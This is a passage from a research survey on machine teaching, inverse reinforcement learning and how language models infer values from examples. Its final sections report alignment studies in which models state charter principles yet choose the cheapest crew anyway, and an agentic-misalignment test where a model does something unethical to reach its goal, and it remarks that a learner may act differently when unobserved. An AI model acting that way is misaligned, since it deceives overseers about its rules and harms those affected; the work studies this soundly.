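If the car used the driver's own features, $G^\top G$ would be the identity matrix $I$, and an example with $\eta\|x\|^2 = 1$ would remove the whole error at once. Doubling the wetness figure changes the outcome greatly. In the table, the driver gives a new exam after each example and shows the next example in the direction of the remaining error.

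| $\eta\|x\|^2$ | Speed error is multiplied by | Wetness error is multiplied by | Examples needed to make both 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | never |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 14 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 52 |

A driver who assumes the car shares her features will choose the first row and triple the wetness error with every example. She will see from her exams that something is wrong and can switch to smaller inputs.

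Liu and colleagues prove that the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy if the teacher keeps her examples small enough. Let $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest factors by which $G$ multiplies a squared length, here 1 and 4. For regression with true labels, their condition becomes

$$0<\eta\,\|x\|^2<\frac{2\,\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}^2},$$

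which means below 0.125 for this car. The condition is stricter than it needs to be. The formula for $e'$ shows that the error shrinks whenever $\eta\|x\|^2$ is below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, or 0.5, and the best value, 0.4, lies outside the range that the theorem allows.

Both limits require $\sigma_{\min}$ to be above zero, and it is zero when the learner lacks a feature. The method therefore works for a car that measures wetness in other units, but not for a car with no wetness sensor.

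How much the teacher has to ask depends on what kind of answer she gets:

- If the learner gives numbers or probabilities, she needs $d$ questions for $d$ features, and she can reuse the same questions in every exam.
- If it reports zero in place of every negative number, $2d$ questions are enough.
- If it only says yes or no, the number of questions grows roughly with $d^2$ and with the accuracy she wants. She must also know the overall length of the weight vector, since doubling all the weights changes no yes-or-no answer.

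When $G$ preserves all lengths and angles, the teacher needs only one exam at the start, because the virtual learner then moves exactly as the real one does. Otherwise she must examine the learner again in each round. She can ask fewer questions if she accepts less accurate exams, but she may then need a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error she will accept. The paper does not prove that teaching is fast when the learner answers only yes or no and the teacher must choose examples from a fixed pool.

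The yes-or-no version was tested on images of the digits 7 and 9. Teacher and learner each saw 24 numbers per image, computed by different random projections. In general, neither set of numbers determines the other, so the one-to-one relation that the theory assumes probably didn't hold, but teaching still worked. The examining teacher kept up with a fully informed one at first but fell behind later. This comparison leaves out the rounds spent on exams, so it measures the savings in examples but not in effort.

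This learner is only partly a black box, because the teacher knows what error it reduces and that it does so in small steps along the gradient. She doesn't need to be told the learning rate, because she can calculate it by examining the learner before and after one random example.

### Watching the learner drive

A teacher who wants to convey a reward function can let the learner drive and compare its trips with her own. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) compares an all-knowing teacher with a black-box teacher on this task. The learner sees one demonstration at a time. It changes its reward weights according to the difference between the demonstration's features and those of its own driving, then plans with the new weights.

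The all-knowing teacher can calculate where each possible demonstration would move the learner's weights and picks the one that brings them closest to her target. The number of demonstrations she needs then grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss in reward. This requires that she knows suitable target weights, that the learner's reward function can produce nearly optimal driving, and that some available demonstration always moves the weights almost straight towards the target.

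The last requirement is extremely strict. With eight linear features, rewards of at most 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof guarantees a loss below 1 only if the weights are within about $10^{-9}$ of the target. If the learning rate is 1, each demonstration's effect on the weights may differ from the intended effect by at most about $10^{-18}$. No realistic collection of roads could meet this condition, so the experiments are more informative about the method than the theorem is.

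The black-box teacher doesn't know how the learner updates its weights. After every five demonstrations, she has the learner drive five times from every starting point. She then demonstrates the trip on which its expected reward differs most from hers. The simulated world had 40 roads of eight types, with hazards such as stones, grass and pedestrians. The learner had already practised on four of the types. The black-box teacher brought the learner to the target much faster than a teacher who picked demonstrations at random. On roads with a lane reserved for shared cars, she even did better than the all-knowing teacher, who aimed at the right weights rather than directly at the reward.

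But the teacher failed when the learner could not represent the reward. In this test, driving in the reserved lane was good if no police were present and bad if they were. A learner that adds up separate weights for "reserved lane" and "police" can't express a penalty for the combination alone. The gap in reward therefore stayed largest on roads with police, so the teacher kept demonstrating those roads without effect and neglected others on which the learner could have improved. Her learner ended up worse than one taught with randomly chosen demonstrations. When Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a reward function that also contained a squared term, she was again much faster than the random teacher. She could also have helped the simpler learner by noticing that the gap wasn't shrinking and moving on to other roads.

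### One trip per lesson

Each exam takes 200 trips, five from each of 40 starting points. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) allows the teacher only one trip per demonstration, though she chooses where it starts. She solves three problems in each round.

The teacher first decides where to watch. She draws 5,000 possible weight vectors for the learner and rates them by how well they fit the trips she has seen. Older trips count for less because the learner has changed since then, and a trip from three rounds ago has 6.4 per cent of the influence of the latest. She then picks the road where her estimate of the learner's driving could be most wrong, ignoring the most extreme 5 per cent of cases.

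After watching the new trip, she starts from the weights she inferred in the previous round and adjusts them to fit it, assuming that the learner follows a maximum-entropy policy.

Finally, she chooses a demonstration. For each candidate trip, she computes

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\pi^L(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is her own policy and $\hat\pi^L$ is her estimate of the learner's. The score is high when she would take the demonstrated actions and the learner would not. Suppose she is certain to take all ten actions of a trip. If the learner would take each of them with probability 0.9, the score is about 2.9. If it would take one of them with probability only 0.05, the score rises to about 52.

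The table shows how many rounds different teachers needed, averaged over 16 runs, before the learner's loss fell to each level.

| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks demonstrations at random | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Watches one trip from a random road | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Chooses the road, but treats old and new trips alike | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Chooses the road and favours new trips | 8 | 19 | 46 |
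| Knows the learner's exact policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Watching one trip per round cut the number of demonstrations needed for the lowest loss by about half. Choosing the road well helped most at the beginning, when it cut the number of rounds from 13 to 8, but by the end it saved only 3 rounds out of 49. A teacher who knew the policy would save another 19 demonstrations. She wouldn't have to know the learning algorithm, but she would have to observe the learner far more. On the schedule that Kamalaruban and colleagues used, the learner makes 1,200 trips for 27 demonstrations, and even those trips give only an estimate of its policy.

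In these tests, the teacher wrongly assumed that the learner plans ahead, when in fact the simulated learner only scored the features of the next cell. Her success suggests that an approximate model can be good enough if she keeps correcting it. But Zayanov and colleagues have no proof that the method always converges, and they tested it only in this one small world. Their teacher also shares the learner's features and assumes that the learner's reward is linear in them. To know when to stop, she needs the learner's true loss, which she can only estimate from her observations.

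Zayanov and colleagues also report that Brown and Niekum's set-cover method, which doesn't choose the order of its demonstrations or respond to the learner's progress, did no better than random demonstrations in earlier tests in this world. In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues looked for ways to order demonstrations when the teacher has little contact with the learner. Learners learned faster from their curriculum than from a random order, both in simulations and with a real robot.

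### When the answers are inconsistent

Some learners repeat a mistake on an example they have already seen, and the teacher who doubles weights can't correct this. If the car still brakes in E after the third round, E's weight is already 4/3, so she doubles nothing and shows nothing new, and the car can keep the same wrong rule forever. She can recognise the cause because the mistake is on an example she has shown. If the lesson stalls on a situation she hasn't shown, she more likely underestimated the number of rules.

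Random slips cause a different problem. If a car with the right rule gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, a quiz of a million questions turns up about 10,000 false mistakes, and the teacher never stops. If she asked each question nine times and accepted the majority answer, only about one quiz in eighty would contain a false mistake, provided the slips are independent. Repetition doesn't help when the learner makes the same slip every time, as a language model may do when it misjudges whether a particular number is prime.

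In *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) considered a learner that estimates an average and a teacher who is wrong about how it does so. According to Zayanov and colleagues, letting the teacher ask for the learner's current estimate sped up teaching considerably, even though the answers were noisy.

A learner may also forget, so its answers are correct when given but soon out of date. Liu and colleagues model this as a random shift in the learner's weights after each example. A teacher who examines the learner only at the start loses track of it and can no longer teach it quickly. If she keeps examining it, she can correct for each shift and teach quickly again. Answers can also change because the learner is learning, as they did in the experiments with one trip per round. There, the teacher who assumed that the driver stayed the same across all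 its trips did well for six rounds, then fell behind, and eventually needed more demonstrations than a teacher who never watched.

A learner that chooses its actions partly at random will also drive differently from one trip to the next. If it takes the right route half the time, a single trip will make it look either competent or incompetent. Five trips from the same place would include both right and wrong routes with probability 15/16. Zayanov and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher may read too much into the latest trip when trips are short, and suggest that she also use older trips or ask for several at a time. More trips would not help if the learner drives differently when the teacher isn't watching, because every method here estimates the learner's rule from the behaviour she observes.

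## Teachers and learners who reason about each other

In most cases so far, the teacher reasons about the learner, while the learner takes every example at face value. A learner can also reason about its teacher, and its conclusions from a demonstration then depend on why it thinks she gave that demonstration.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function she might have and updates these probabilities by watching her. If she makes coffee every morning, for example, the robot should learn to help her get coffee, not to want coffee itself. Because they share the reward, she benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, though neither is a goal in itself.

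### Why expert behaviour can be a poor lesson

In one of their examples, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. If the human thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

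Making one of each brings a total of $1 + 50 = 51$, while two staples bring $92(1-\theta)$ and two paperclips $92\theta$. She should therefore make one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert behaviour isn't always the best reply to a robot that expects it. The average gain is small, from 69 to about 69.3, because $\theta$ falls in this range only 11 per cent of the time, but even a robot that knew $\theta$ from the start would earn hardly any more.

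They also tested the idea on a grid with a robot that uses maximum-entropy learning. An expert goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns about little else. Their instructive human picks the trip $\tau$ that maximises

$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau) \;-\; \eta\,\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\|^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ contains the feature totals of the trip, and $\phi_\theta$ contains the totals the robot expects on average from someone with weights $\theta$. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to be understood. In the paper's illustration, her trip visits both good places. Over 500 random reward functions, robots taught this way lost less reward than robots that watched an expert.

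The robot learned best when it expected the human to be good but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a trip, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that make the same trip optimal.

To choose an instructive trip, the human has to know how the robot will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show how to compute the best pair of strategies for the human and the robot, but the two must then coordinate perfectly in advance. That would allow them to agree on a code, which theorists of teaching exclude as collusion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a human to follow such a strategy. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) computed solutions for larger games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In these solutions, the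 human teaches, and the robot obtains more reward for her because it interprets her behaviour as teaching.

### Literal and pedagogic behaviour

A real robot may not know whether the person it is watching is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer. They define four players:

- The *literal human* $H_0$ acts well by her own reward, or nearly so, and ignores the robot.
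- The *literal robot* $R_0$ assumes that it is watching $H_0$ and responds as well as possible.
- The *pedagogic human* $H_1$ chooses behaviour that is informative to $R_0$.
- The *pedagogic robot* $R_1$ assumes that it is watching $H_1$ and responds as well as possible.

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, given that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is forbidden, the literal human and the pedagogic human both take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, the literal human is equally likely to take either, while the pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

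Suppose the robot initially thinks that the grass is allowed with probability 1/2. When the literal robot sees someone on the pavement, it computes

$$P(\text{allowed}\mid\text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1} = \tfrac13.$$

For the pedagogic robot the probability is zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could.

Suppose that crossing the grass saves the robot four minutes if it is allowed and is as bad as losing four minutes if it is forbidden. The robot can also ask first, which takes one minute. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot believes there is a $\tfrac13$ chance that crossing is allowed, so it asks, for an average gain of $4\cdot\tfrac13-1=\tfrac13$ of a minute. The pedagogic robot walks around the grass without asking.

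| Human | Robot | Minutes gained if allowed | Minutes gained if forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 3.5 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### The ranking and what it means for a teacher

Write $U_{ij}$ for the payoff that human $H_i$ and robot $R_j$ share. Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in every game with a shared payoff:

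$$U_{11}\;\ge\;U_{10}\;\ge\;U_{00}\;\ge\;U_{01}.$$

Each step of the proof changes only one player. The first inequality holds because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. The second requires only that $H_1$ do at least as well as $H_0$ with the literal robot, so $H_1$ doesn't have to be the best possible teacher. The third holds because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$. It wouldn't be enough for $R_0$ to improve on some earlier robot, because it has to do at least as well as $R_1$, which comes later.

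The order of the four averages therefore stays the same when the human teaches less reliably. Under one of Milli and Dragan's formulas, the pedagogic human chooses each demonstration with probability proportional to how strongly it makes the literal robot believe the truth. If the grass is allowed, she uses it three times out of four instead of always, and the four averages become 1.5, 1.375, 1.25 and 1.

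A teacher who adapts her lesson to a literal learner thus loses nothing if the learner is more sophisticated, as long as it expects the kind of lesson she gives. In the table, her result rises from 1.5 with the literal learner to 2 with the more sophisticated one. The worst pair is a person who gives no thought to teaching and a robot that assumes an intention behind everything she does.

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is safer, which is true in the worst case. The literal robot does worst with a literal human, and the pedagogic robot can't do better with her. But with the payoffs in the table, the pedagogic robot has the higher average payoff if more than a third of people teach, so it may still be the better choice. Milli and Dragan also describe misinterpretation as worse in one direction, but the two pairs they compare differ in both the human and the robot. Choosing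 the wrong robot lowers the payoff by 0.5 with a pedagogic human, but only by 0.25 with a literal one.

The ranking doesn't cover a teacher who overestimates a literal learner. Suppose the robot is initially 80 per cent sure that the grass is allowed, and the human expects it to read her intentions. She walks on the grass if it is allowed and otherwise demonstrates nothing, trusting the robot to realise that she would have shown it the grass if she could. A pedagogic robot realises this, but a literal one learns nothing from the missing demonstration and crosses the grass even when it is forbidden. The literal robot gains 2.4 minutes on average, compared with 3.0 if she adapts to it and 2.6 if she doesn't think about teaching. If she is unsure which kind of robot she has, it is safer to teach it as if it were literal.

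### The experiment with people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a second person would see their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points. Participants in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

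Each robot then guessed which of the eight reward functions was true, so a random guess would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table ranks the pairs by how accurately the robot guessed.

| People | Robot | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pedagogic | 1 | 2 |
| Teaching | Literal | 2 | 1 |
| Only performing | Literal | 3 | 3 |
| Only performing | Pedagogic | 4 | 4 |

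As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only performing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so Milli and Dragan's result is best read as showing no advantage for the pedagogic robot. The benefit of teaching is better established, since Ho and colleagues also found that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works better on demonstrations from people showing a task than from people just doing it.

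The result doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that $R_1$ is the best response to the human it is paired with. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better. Real teachers must differ from the model in some way that hurts the pedagogic robot more.

One possibility is that people who are trying to teach sometimes act literally. The pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of the teaching participants better, while the literal model fit 89.7 per cent of the others better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 30 per cent of the supposed teachers acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent. Its accuracy was 97 per cent when every simulated person chose half of her actions by each model, but 90 per cent when the mix varied between people as it seemed to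 in the data. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot still outperformed the literal one in these simulations. Milli and Dragan therefore suspect that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is more robust to these too.

### Why a better model of people may not help

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, but its guesses didn't improve. The new model was the mixture of literal and pedagogic actions, which predicted the participants' behaviour far better than either the literal or the pedagogic model alone.

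They point out that one model can be better than another at predicting behaviour from goals and still be worse at inferring goals from behaviour. Their example has two goals, A and B, nine demonstrations along three routes, and two models that agree about people with goal A but not about people with goal B.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from people with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
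| Demonstrations from people with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| First model, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the data four times as probable as the second does. But suppose the robot considers both goals equally likely in advance. Under the first model, Route 2 tells it nothing, so it gives the three true goals behind the Route 2 demonstrations a probability of $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Under the second model the figure is $\tfrac13\cdot(\tfrac23)^2 \approx 0.148$. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse their conclusion.)

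The second model does better only because goal B is twice as common in the data as the robot assumes. If the robot used the correct frequency, the first model would give 0.148 and the second 0.128. This effect therefore doesn't arise for a robot with a perfect model and correct starting probabilities. But no robot has a perfect model of people, and when two models are both partly wrong, the one that predicts people more accurately can still be worse for inferring their goals.

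*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Skalse and Abate on how wrong a learner can be about its teacher and still infer a suitable reward function. If the learner assumes the teacher behaves optimally, that assumption must be exactly right. A learner that expects people to make mistakes, and to make serious ones less often, can be wrong about the teacher in quite a range of ways.

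### Learners that ask why the teacher chose an example

Some evidence also favours learners that reason about their teachers. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study a learner that improves its weights in small steps. In each round, the teacher draws 20 examples at random, and the learner reports its prediction for each. The teacher then shows the learner the example she expects to bring it closest to the target. Because she works from predictions, she and the learner can use different features.

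An ordinary learner takes one step based on the chosen example. The teacher-aware learner then takes a second step, towards weights that would explain why the teacher preferred this example to the others:

$$w \leftarrow w - 2\beta\eta^2\,(g_{\text{chosen}}-\bar g).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the learner's error on an example, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term $\bar g$ is the average of this gradient over all available examples, weighted by how likely the learner thinks the teacher was to choose each one. A larger $\beta$ means the learner is more confident that the teacher picks the most useful example.

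Suppose the car that has to learn a following distance of $\theta = 1$ starts at $w = 0$, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$. The teacher can choose between two true examples, one at speed 1 and one at speed 2.

| Example shown | Ordinary learner's new weight | Teacher-aware learner's new weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 2 (the more useful one) | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Speed 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

With a helpful driver, the second step brings the car closer to 1. But if the driver picks the example at speed 1 by chance, the car infers that a driver with a high target would have shown the other example, and it ends up further from 1 than it started. With a driver who always picks at random, both learners reach about 0.25 on average after one example, but the teacher-aware learner's results vary much more.

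Yuan and colleagues tested the method on regression, image classification, simplifying equations and inverse reinforcement learning. Within 2,000 steps, the teacher-aware learner converged, while the ordinary learner made only limited progress on most tasks. The teacher-aware learner kept an advantage even when it could compare the chosen example with just one of the others. Part of this gain may come from moving further in each round. All the learners used a learning rate of 0.001, and with a typical $\beta$ of 10,000 the second step has twenty times the weight of the first.

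The theorem guarantees less than the experiments show. Under certain conditions, a teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress as an ordinary one if $\beta$ is large enough. One condition is that the learner would also rate the chosen example as the most useful. But the proof makes $\beta$ so large that the second step almost disappears, so the theorem doesn't establish a large gain.

The teacher doesn't have to be helpful, as long as the learner knows how she chooses examples. When she always showed the least useful one, the ordinary learner barely improved, but a learner that knew this could reverse the sign of $\beta$ and still learn well.

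In a further test, 20 university students taught both kinds of learner which squares of a small map were good or bad. In each round, a student saw the learner's current estimates and picked the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on every measure, though not as well as with a machine teacher. When the teacher picked arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner had no advantage and its results varied much more, as in the car example.

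This looks more favourable to pedagogic learners than Milli and Dragan's experiment, but the students had an easier task. They chose from ten options and could see what the learner still had wrong, whereas Ho and colleagues' participants designed a whole route without feedback. A learner can probably interpret a choice from a short list more easily, because it knows exactly what the teacher decided not to show.

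### Language models as teachers

A language model might be a more predictable teacher than a person. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a task where a learner collects rewards while moving down a network of points. The learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best path it can find. The teacher sees the whole network and one path the learner took, and may reveal one connection.

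A teacher who reasons about the learner infers from the learner's path which connections it probably doesn't know, then reveals the one that should help most. A simpler strategy is to reveal the connection between the points with the highest rewards, but this doesn't help if the learner already knows that connection. People's scores fell into two groups, which fits a mixture of these strategies. Most of the language models scored near the top, and the model of a teacher who reasons about the learner best explained their choices. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the exceptions, with more mixed runs.

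A good fit doesn't prove that the language models reason this way, and their behaviour differed from people's in another test. People taught better when they first had to mark three connections the learner might not know, and the benefit lasted after this step was removed. The language models also marked suitable connections, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve, and some models taught worse.

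The learner in this task was literal and only added the revealed connection to what it knew. A learner that reasoned about its teacher could also have drawn conclusions from the connections she left out. Milli and Dragan's results are a reason not to assume, from the good fit alone, that doing so with a language model would help the learner.

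## Language models taught values from examples that fit several values

Suppose a language model learns to plan a driver's trips from her past choices. She always picks the route that avoids the school, because she doesn't want to endanger children, and so far that route has also been the scenic one. The model has the concepts of a school and of a view, so it isn't missing a feature, unlike a car that can't sense an unsteady cyclist. But her choices fit both "avoid schools" and "take the scenic route", and she will find out which rule the model adopted only when a scenic route leads past a school.

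### When a value and a habit coincide

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested which kind of rule language models pick. They combined eleven deep values, such as not harming others or correcting past errors, with twenty pairs of shallow preferences, such as formal or informal address. Crowdworkers had rated these preferences as shallow. Each item describes a user who chooses between two AI tools. In the examples, one value always comes with one shallow preference. In the test, the pairing is reversed:

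| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always takes the first) | avoids harm, adapts to the user | corrects past errors, never adapts |
| Test (the model predicts the user's choice) | avoids harm, never adapts | corrects past errors, adapts to the user |

In the test, a model that learned the value will predict the first option, and one that learned the shallow preference will predict the second. The *deep value generalisation rate* is the share of predictions that follow the value. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5.

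Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the newest from April 2025. The rate was 0.30 over about 105,000 answers, and every model scored below 0.5. They then repeated the test with two different prompts, one asking the model to reason step by step before answering and the other explicitly telling it to go by the deep value.

| Model | Plain question | Reasons first | Told to follow the value |
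|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Larger models did no better. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model had the higher rate, and the average difference was 0.07. Reasoning lowered the rate, apparently because the models kept mentioning the shallow features as they reasoned. The explicit instruction raised the rate slightly, but it stayed well below chance.

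The number of examples made almost no difference. The rate was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. This would be expected, because the value and the shallow preference coincide in every example, so adding examples removes neither rule from the consistent set. A single example with the reversed pairing would contradict the shallow rule.

A low rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because both rules fit the examples equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that values don't always guide people's choices, and they consider differences between models more informative than the raw rate. They also didn't measure how well people would do on the same task. People predicted a user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time when told which value the user held, but the models had to infer the value from examples. Models also did well when told the values, so their difficulty seems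 to lie in inferring them.

The driver could not have reliably predicted which rule her model would pick. The models followed the user's value at an average rate of 0.30, so the shallow rule was more likely, but the rate depended on the value. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism. Pairs of models gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 58 per cent expected if each had followed the value at random in 30 per cent of cases, so the models share some tendencies that depend on the question. But nobody has described these tendencies well enough for a teacher to rely on them, as she could on a known ranking of rules. She can more easily add an example in which the value and the habit conflict, provided she has noticed that they coincide.

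### Examples in a prompt and examples in training

The examples in this test were part of the prompt, so they didn't change the model's weights. The test therefore measures a preference among rules the model had already learned in training. The model also had to predict somebody else's choice, and it can predict that a user will choose the formal tool without becoming more formal itself.

Developers usually try to give a model values by training it on thousands of examples, each of which changes the weights a little. The model might then settle on a different rule from the one it would infer if it saw examples in a prompt. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave this question to later work. What the model learned before seeing the examples could matter in both cases, and several groups have tried to change the outcome by changing that earlier learning.

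### The same examples after different documents

Developers first train a language model to continue large amounts of ordinary text, then train it on examples of how an assistant should behave. In *midtraining*, which comes between these stages, the model is trained on many documents, often written by other models, that describe how an AI behaves and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues proposed using such documents to influence what a model learns from later examples.

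*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk could follow a charter or maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The charter gives each voyage to a qualified crew, with priority for crews with the fewest voyages that year, and never mentions cost.

The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both copies then received the same general training and the same 8,192 examples. In every example, the crew selected under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples fit both rules. The researchers tested both copies on voyages where the two rules select different crews.

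| Documents | Follows the rule in its documents | The same, when 2% of the examples contradict that rule |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column shows that the same examples can teach a model opposite rules, depending on which documents it was trained on first. The comparison is well controlled, since both sets of documents had the same plan and the model that planned them was given neither rule. The effect also appeared in other models and with other amounts of text. However, most results come from a single training run, in a world much simpler than those where developers want models to have good values.

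For the second column, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that fit only the opposing rule. This removes the charter from the consistent set, and a learner that eliminates contradicted rules would drop it after the first of the 164. Baines and colleagues present the result as a sign that midtraining is fragile, but the documents influence the choice among rules that fit the examples and can't be expected to preserve a rule that doesn't. The result is still bad news for a developer, who can rarely be sure that 98 per cent of her examples are right, let alone all of them.

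The teacher might not notice the change by talking to the model. With or without the contradicting examples, the charter-trained models knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they put rules before profit; only their choices of crew differed. The teachers who examine a black-box learner assume that its answers reveal the rule it will act on. Here, answers about particular crews did reveal that rule, but answers about principles did not.

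### The training method matters too

Baines and colleagues also varied the learning algorithm, using voyages from the same ambiguous set each time. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce given answers, while in *reinforcement learning* it produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. After supervised fine-tuning, a model trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 34 percentage points more often than a control model did. After reinforcement learning without a reasoning stage, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew.

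Models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted phrases from the charter, used them to narrow the options, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. They could still retrieve what the documents had taught them, but they didn't act on it. A teacher who knew the documents and the examples but was mistaken about the training method would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### Separating the effect of the documents from that of the examples

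Documents can also change a model's values directly, without affecting how it interprets later examples. Baines and colleagues checked for this when they repeated an experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining* on six models. The documents linked cream cheese to either affordability or America, and the later examples expressed a liking for cream cheese. If the documents guide the model's interpretation, the cheese examples should make it favour affordable things after the affordability documents and American things after the America documents.

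Let $T$ be the model's score on the value in question. The first sign in each bracket says whether the model read the documents, and the second whether it saw the cheese examples. The quantity of interest is

$$\big[T(+,+)-T(-,+)\big]-\big[T(+,-)-T(-,-)\big].$$

The first bracket is the documents' effect when the examples follow, and the second is their effect without the examples. If the documents simply make the model more pro-American, the two brackets are equal and their difference is zero.

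| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **0.160** |
| Gemma | **0.115** | 0.043 (marginal) |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Nemo | **0.199** | 0.010 |
| Granite | **0.084** | **0.062** |

The six results in bold are clearly positive. In OLMo, Qwen and Nemo, the copies that had read the American documents were more pro-American without the cheese examples than with them. So documents can affect how a model interprets examples, but at this scale a teacher can't rely on it, and success with one value doesn't predict success with another. For example, Nemo had the largest effect for affordability and almost none for America.

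The documents did reduce the harm from bad examples in another repeated experiment. It used a test of *agentic misalignment*, which gives a model that can act on its own a chance to do something unethical to achieve its goal. After training on the documents and only good examples, one Qwen model misbehaved 6 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of the examples were bad, it misbehaved 31 per cent of the time with the documents and 65 per cent without them. When 20 per cent were bad, it misbehaved 67 per cent of the time even with the documents, the same rate as before any of this training.

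### Rules that no example demonstrates

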